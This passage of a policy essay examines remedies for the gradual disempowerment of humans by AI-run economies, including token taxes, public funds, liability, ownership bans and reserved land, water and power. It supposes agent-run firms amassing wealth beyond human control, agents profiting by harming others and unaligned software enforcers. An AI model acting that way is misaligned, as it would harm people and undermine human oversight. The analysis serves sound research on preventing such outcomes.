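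*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI surveillance and automated police would help governments suppress resistance. But a long period without successful resistance would not prove that people's loss of influence was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats permanence as a claim that needs its own evidence. People often delegate decisions while keeping the right to change the rules or dismiss the delegate. They would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost their influence and had no realistic way to regain it.

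Government actions around 2026 offer evidence for both sides. New laws in California and Europe count against the idea that governments can only watch. In January 2026, California began to enforce two laws. One requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the other restricts pricing algorithms that competitors share. European rules that apply from 9 December 2026 make producers liable for defective software as well as defective goods.

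But in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, and the European Commission had already dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI. Governments have a strong reason to hesitate before restricting AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a White House report which found that AI investment added 1.3% to American output in the first half of 2025. The California and European laws deal with accidents, defects and prices. None of them limits how much wealth machine-run firms can build up, which is the scenario's central step, so they are little evidence of whether governments would act to stop it.

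*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests why governments might act too late. Officials spend money and staff on crises that voters can see, so the offices that plan for slower dangers lose their experts and eventually can't do the work. In Sahoo's simulation, giving people ways to contest AI decisions delays the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years, but doesn't prevent it. These numbers come from equations he chose, not from data about real governments. He proposes limits on corporate political speech and budgets for long-term risks that only a large majority could cut. Many countries already limit political spending by companies, but in the United States a 2010 Supreme Court decision stands in the way.

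### Matching remedies to causes

The automation tax and the charges on computing capacity described earlier would change how much firms automate. The remedies below aim at other steps.

| Remedy | What it would interrupt | Who has to agree | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | The loss of public revenue as wages shrink | One country, for sales to its own residents | Value-added tax on foreign digital services |
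| Public fund or universal capital | Profits going only to a few owners | One parliament, and every later one | Norway's oil fund, Alaska's dividend |
| Liability and insurance | Agents earning money by harming others | One country's lawmakers or courts | Compulsory car insurance |
| Limits on ownership | Wealth building up without human owners | Most countries where a company can register | Bans on legal personhood for AI in Utah and Idaho |
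| Competition law | A few firms keeping prices high | The authorities of large markets | Existing cartel law |
| Reserved resources | Machines outbidding people for necessities | Whoever controls the land, river or grid | South Africa's water reserve |

Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will try harder to get round a restriction the more money it costs them. The researchers expect limits on AI to delay the problem rather than solve it, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

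### Taxing AI by the token

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. Under the proposal by Irwin and colleagues, a 10% tax would add 10 cents to each dollar charged, and the money would go to the country where the customer uses the model. Countries without their own AI companies would therefore collect it too.

A formula that they take from Korinek and Lockwood shows why governments might need the money. The most that a government can raise from taxing work, as a share of output, is:

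(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, the limit is 46% of output. If their share falls to 10%, the limit is less than 10% of output.

AI companies might under-report their tokens, so the cloud companies that run their models would count them instead. If that failed, the tax office could charge an average rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors could inspect the model itself. Rates would also have to vary by language, because the same sentence can take twice as many tokens, and so incur twice the tax, in one language as in another. A company could still avoid the tax by running a model on its own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for future research.

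The token tax has a larger gap when it comes to the production web. It would apply only when a final customer uses AI, not when one business sells to another. This avoids taxing the same work several times and favouring giant firms that do everything themselves. But it also means a mining company run by agents could trade with a steel company run by agents forever without paying the tax. The tax could help fund public services while people are still the main customers, but it wouldn't slow an economy that had stopped selling to them.

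A government could tax the income of machine-run companies instead. Arbel and colleagues think this might reduce work by AI less than income tax reduces work by people, since people can choose leisure over work and software may not be able to. But human investors could still build fewer machines or build them elsewhere.

### Giving everyone a share

A public fund could hold shares on everyone's behalf. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose that firms receiving large public grants, contracts or computing time should give the fund 1% to 5% of their shares. A levy on the value that machines produce would bring in more money, with discounts for firms that train workers or create new kinds of jobs. The fund would pay every citizen a dividend and support displaced workers, education and public services.

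The levy depends on knowing how much of a product's value came from machines. Suppose a lawyer and an agent together draft a contract worth $1,000 that neither could draft alone. Without either one there would be no contract, so each seems to have contributed the whole $1,000. One method that Syed and colleagues suggest, the Shapley value, averages what each adds over every order in which they could have joined the work, which gives them $500 each. But a tax office would have to do this for millions of tasks, using records that the firms supply, and nobody has tried it.

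Stakes of a few per cent would not replace anyone's wages. If an American public fund owned 5% of Nvidia and the company kept paying its shareholders $28.1 billion a quarter, the fund would receive about $5.6 billion a year, or roughly $16 for each American. Norway's fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen partly because the state takes 78% of the profit from oil production. The American government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, so such holdings are politically possible, but that stake pays no dividend to citizens.

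*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a form of universal capital in which the state would tax AI once to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Parliament wouldn't have to vote for the payments each year, but it could still change the law. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help reduce a budget deficit. Voters could punish him for that, which is why public ownership works best as a remedy while voters still have power.

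### Making owners pay for harm

Liability would make owners pay for the damage their agents do. If the law firm in the earlier example had to compensate its clients in full, skipping the $80 check would cost it $500 on average instead of $50, so it would pay for the check.

An owner could avoid this by putting her agent in a company with few assets. If the company has $10,000 and its agent causes $1 million of damage, the victims get at most $10,000. Compulsory insurance would cover much of the rest, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for dangerous agents. Drivers and operators of nuclear power stations already need such insurance. But insurers can price a risk only if they have some idea how often it occurs, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

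Liability also covers only what the law counts as a wrong, so even perfect liability would not stop agents from outbidding people for land. Victims can sue if an agent breaks into their computer system, but a family that an agent outbids for a field has no claim, because the seller was free to take the higher price.

### Who may own, and who may agree

A ban on machines owning property would ensure that every company's profits legally belonged to a person. Utah and Idaho have ruled out legal personhood for AI, and the critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* would want every company to have a human owner unless there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned. Competition doesn't obviously work against such a ban, since an agent can manage capital just as quickly for an owner as for itself.

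An easy way around the ban is to pay someone to be the owner on paper. Governments can catch this only if they know who really controls a company and who benefits from it. Britain has made companies name the people who control them since 2016, but the United States exempted its domestic companies from a similar rule in 2025. A company could also register in a country that doesn't check who controls it, so the ban would work only if many countries adopted it or a few large ones refused to deal with such companies. The ban also wouldn't stop a human owner from approving everything her software recommends.

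Competition law could stop a few firms from using their control of chips or models to overcharge everyone else. It is less effective against the pricing programs described earlier, which keep prices high without communicating, because cartel law generally requires an agreement. California's new law covers algorithms that competitors share, but it doesn't clearly cover programs that arrive at the same high price on their own.

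The same laws can also prevent useful agreements, such as a promise among Critch's boards to keep supervising their software. A government could exempt agreements about human oversight if officials approved each one and checked that the firms weren't using it to raise prices. Neither change would protect people from machine-run firms that competed fiercely with each other for land.

### Setting land, water and power aside

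Reserved access would protect people even if every other remedy failed, because it doesn't depend on how much money they have. In the land auction, people held only 5 of the 100 plots after 90 years. If the law had reserved 40 plots to grow food for people, people would have had at least 40, however much the funds bid.

Governments already reserve some resources for people on a small scale. South African law sets aside water for basic human needs, usually 25 litres a day for each person, before anyone can get a licence to use the rest. That is enough for drinking, cooking and basic washing but not for growing food. North Dakota has restricted corporate ownership of farmland since 1932, with exceptions for family companies. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can make large new data centres cut their electricity use in an emergency so that homes keep their power, but the law doesn't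 affect what homes pay at other times.

A country can reserve its own land and water without anyone else's consent, and it gives up some income but not necessarily any growth. However, the income it gives up may keep rising. Suppose a reserved field earns $1,000 a year from wheat and could earn $50,000 as a data-centre site. The farmer and the data-centre company could share an extra $49,000 a year if they persuaded officials to lift the restriction, and there would be thousands of such fields. A public trust that can't sell the land would resist this pressure better than individual farmers, and a constitutional rule that takes more than one vote to change would also make the restriction harder to lift.

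Either way, somebody has to enforce the rule. If software enforced it, reserved land would be no safer than the property rights that Millidge doubted. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* similarly argues that under any binding law, the question becomes whether the enforcer is aligned. Reserved access would therefore be much safer if people could still open the valves and switch on the power themselves.
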